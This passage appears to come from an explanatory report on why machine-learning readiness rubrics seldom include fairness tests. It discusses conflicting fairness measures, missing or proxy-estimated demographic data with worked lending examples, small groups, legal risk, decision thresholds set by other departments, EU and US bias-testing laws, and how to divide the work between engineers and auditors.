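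This explanation is incomplete. Breck and colleagues interviewed teams from many product areas and included a fairness test. Booking.com's framework also comes from commercial engineering, and it requires a fairness check at every maturity level. Anyone who adopts the 2017 list today can add the tests it lacks.

### No agreed right answer

A fairness test has no single correct result, because teams have to choose between conflicting measures. This probably discourages teams from including one. In the 2020 survey by Serban and colleagues, the most widely adopted of the 29 practices was capturing the training objective in a metric that is easy to measure and understand, and fairness rarely has such a metric.

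Practitioners often don't know where to start. Boufaied and colleagues found that some of their interviewees at first confused fairness with accuracy. Some practitioners at the South American company looked for bias using accuracy, precision and recall, which show differences between groups only if a team calculates them for each group separately. Das and colleagues analysed 4,212 issues and comments about fairness libraries and found that developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting and often asked others which method to use. AI Fairness 360, a popular library, offers about 70 measures, which is little help to developers who don't know how to choose one.

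Vague requirements make this worse. Boufaied and colleagues cite one from earlier research, that a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Taken literally, this could forbid a lender from considering an applicant's debts. A team could test a more specific requirement, such as "Before each release, at the decision threshold in use, the true positive rates for men and women must differ by at most 5 percentage points."

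Engineers already decide how stale a model may become, how much a feature must contribute and how slow a server may be, and the rubric includes tests of all three. Setting a tolerance for fairness is harder because the people who choose it usually don't bear the consequences. A bank that tolerates a slow server loses customers, but if it tolerates a large gap in true positive rates, people who would have repaid their loans are refused. This is a good reason to have someone senior approve the tolerance, but it doesn't justify leaving it unset.

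### Missing group data

A bank can't compare groups if it doesn't know who belongs to them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for handling this problem, reports that privacy, legal and regulatory constraints often prevent teams from obtaining complete demographic data. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long barred lenders from asking most applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders may ask for age, so they can compare age groups much more easily than racial groups.

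A team can sometimes estimate group membership from a proxy, such as surname and address, but random errors in these estimates tend to hide differences between groups. In this invented example, the proxy puts 10% of each group's members in the wrong group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 900 people, 80% approved | 100 people, 60% approved | 20 points |
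| Membership according to the proxy | 820 people, 80% approved | 180 people, 70% approved | 10 points |

Half of the people the proxy assigns to group B really belong to group A, because even a small share of the larger group is a lot of people. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval within each group, then

measured gap = true gap × (*b* − *a*),

where *b* is the share of people assigned to group B who really belong to it, and *a* is the share of people assigned to group A who really belong to group B. Here *b* is 0.50 and *a* is 10 / 820, or about 0.01, so the measured gap is slightly under half the true one. A bank that knew these shares could correct its estimate by dividing by *b* − *a*.

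The correction can fail when the proxy's mistakes are related to approval. Suppose the proxy recognises members of group B mainly when they live in neighbourhoods where the group is a majority. If people in those neighbourhoods also have lower incomes, the proxy will miss many of the group's better-off members, and the corrected gap may be too large.

Where the law permits it, a voluntary survey avoids guessing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The bank can partly check this because it has everyone's scores. If the model would approve 82% of those who answered and 70% of those who didn't, the survey is a poor sample of the bank's customers.

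When only some of the data are missing, a team can calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with what it knows. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) is about bounding and estimating fairness this way. Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers who repaid, 100 of whom didn't state their sex.

| | Borrowers | The model would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Women | 450 | 342 (76%) |
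| Not stated | 100 | 70 (70%) |

Among those who answered, the gap is 4 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of 5. To find the largest possible gap, the bank assumes that the 70 unknown borrowers the model would approve are all men and the other 30 are all women. The approval rates are then 430 / 520 for men and 342 / 480 for women, a gap of about 11 points. The opposite assumption gives a gap of about 4 points in favour of women. The test is therefore inconclusive on the data alone, even before the bank allows for sampling error.

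Missing group data is the strongest practical objection, since a bank may be able to do very little about it. But it rarely justifies recording nothing. A bank that can't test for racial differences can still compare age groups and state in its readiness report that it has not tested for differences by race.

### Small groups and late outcomes

Even when a team knows which group each person belongs to, it may have too few people in some groups to reach a conclusion. One practitioner told de Souza Santos and colleagues that a lack of data on underrepresented groups made it hard to test how well a model worked for them. Teams may skip the test because they expect an inconclusive result, but this is only an inference. A rubric could make skipping it less tempting by letting teams record "inconclusive" as a legitimate result, along with the number of people tested and a date for the next attempt.

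Late outcomes make fairness harder to test in lending, but they affect other tests too, so they don't explain why fairness in particular gets so little attention. Breck and colleagues kept the tests for staleness and for model quality before serving in their rubric, even though they acknowledge that both are harder to carry out when labels are expensive.

Group data can arrive late as well. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) examines how reporting delays affect estimates of disparities. If applicants can state their ethnicity at any time after applying, the bank will know it for a smaller share of this month's applicants than of last year's, so recent results should have wider margins of error.

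### The risk of a written record

A failed fairness test creates a document that a regulator or opposing lawyer may later ask to see. The ML Test Score adds to this risk by rewarding teams for circulating the results of manual tests, which a cautious lawyer might not want them to do.

There is little direct evidence that this fear stops teams from testing. De Souza Santos and colleagues report five kinds of obstacle, and legal risk isn't one of them, though interviewees may be reluctant to mention it. But the US Congress considered the problem serious enough to write a protection into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a lender tests itself for discrimination and takes appropriate action to correct any likely violations, the results are privileged, which limits their use against it. Regulation B limits the privilege to tests that produce new information, such as sending trained testers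 to apply for loans. A statistical analysis of existing loan files doesn't qualify, so the privilege would not cover most of the tests a readiness rubric could include.

Some lenders may therefore have their lawyers commission such analyses to try to keep the results confidential. If so, fairness testing could be more common than studies of engineers and public code suggest.

Avoiding the test is a poor defence, because an opponent who obtains the bank's decisions and the necessary group data can calculate the gap. The bank would then have to explain a gap it had never looked for. If it had found and fixed the problem itself, it would at least have harmed fewer people.

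Law can also encourage testing. Serban and colleagues found in a 2021 survey that teams were more likely to explain results to users than to adopt most of the other practices. They suggested that more mature legislation, such as the right to an explanation, might be the reason. They didn't test this idea, but it fits the low adoption of third-party audits, which few laws then required.

### Thresholds that somebody else sets

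Engineers may leave out tests of the decision threshold because they don't choose it. At a bank, credit risk managers may set the threshold after the model is finished, and at a hospital, a committee of doctors may set it. The engineers deliver a score and regard its use as another department's responsibility. None of the interview studies described here measures how often this happens, so this too is an inference.

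If another department chooses the threshold, that would help explain why so many threshold tests check only that the code applies a given number correctly. But it is a weak reason to leave the threshold out of a rubric. Engineers can store its value alongside the model, with the name of the person who chose it and the costs that justify it. A change to the threshold could then trigger the same release checks as a change to the model. The ML Test Score already requires engineers to track data that other teams produce, and a threshold set by another department is no harder to track.

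If nobody is responsible for testing whether decisions are fair, each department may assume that another has done it. Several Google teams told Breck and colleagues that they didn't need their own monitoring because the engineers of a larger system would notice any problems. Breck and colleagues replied that a small system's errors could be lost in the noise of the larger one. Similarly, a bank could overlook unfair decisions about a small group if its overall approval rate looks normal.

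### What the law requires

No law described here requires a company to use a readiness rubric. The main rules on testing for bias differ widely in what they demand and when they apply.

| Law | What it requires | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring | examine data for possible biases, and take steps to prevent and reduce them | applies from December 2, 2027 |
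| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | the same | applies from August 2, 2028 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | no specific bias test, and a federal rule says there is no liability for disparate impact | rule in force since July 21, 2026 |
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, on employment | no specific bias test, but employers may have to justify unequal selection rates | in force |
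| New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools | a yearly independent audit of selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | enforced since July 2023 |

The European dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment only delays the Act's requirements and leaves the main problem unsolved, which in Raposo's view is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

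The bias rule in Article 10 of the Act, as published in 2024, covers training, validation and testing data. It addresses biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but does not specify a measure, tolerance or minimum group size. Until more detailed standards appear, a European bank preparing for December 2027 has to make much the same choices as a team designing its own test for Model 7.

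The 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must use strong safeguards and show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. This weakens the argument that privacy law makes fairness tests impossible in Europe, though the bank still has to obtain the data.

If the courts accept the new federal rule, lenders in the United States will have less reason to look for unintended differences. But Title VII still bans disparate impact in employment, so a bank could face more legal pressure to test the model that screens its job applicants than the one that screens its borrowers.

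New York City's law is the most specific of these rules because it names both the groups and the measure. But it sets no limit on disparity, so an employer can comply by publishing a very unequal result. Auditors may also leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

### One rubric or a separate audit

Some of these difficulties are arguments for leaving fairness out of an engineering rubric and giving it to auditors. An auditor from outside the team has less reason to choose a flattering measure or a generous tolerance. A small audit group can hold data on race or disability without giving every engineer access. Auditors can also investigate questions that automated tests can't settle, such as whether healthcare spending is a fair stand-in for medical need, or why blind customers never apply for loans. And if fairness is only one point among 28, managers may assume a high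 score covers it.

The main argument against separation is that a separate audit comes too rarely and too late. A bank that retrains its model every night produces 365 versions a year, and a yearly audit might examine only one. Many causes of unfairness also enter early, when engineers choose the data and features. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that checks a dataset for bias inside the code editor, before developers commit to a model. Its creators argue that bias is easier to fix at this stage. This is plausible, since replacing a feature in a prototype takes less work than replacing it in a system that thousands of people use. However, checking the data can't replace testing the finished model.

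A rubric that leaves fairness to auditors may also leave it unchecked, unless the law or the company requires an audit. In the 2021 survey by Serban and colleagues, third-party audits of applications were among the least adopted of the 14 practices.

Separation causes another problem if auditors and engineers don't talk to each other. At the South American company, testers had only a small role in fairness work, and de Souza Santos and colleagues concluded that this gave teams a narrower view of the problem. Conversely, auditors who never see the pipeline might find that a model refuses too many young borrowers without learning that a broken feature is the cause.

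The work is probably best divided. Serban and colleagues list testing for bias and outside audits as separate practices, and a company can require both. The people responsible for fairness would approve the groups, measure, tolerance and decision threshold, and would review the choice of outcome. Engineers would run the test on every new version of the model, which would have to pass before release under the rubric. Auditors would check from time to time that the test still measures the right thing.

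At the bank, a committee might set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in true positive rates between age groups, and the release gate would apply it every night. Engineers who think the tolerance is too strict could ask the committee to change it, but they couldn't change it themselves on the evening of a release.
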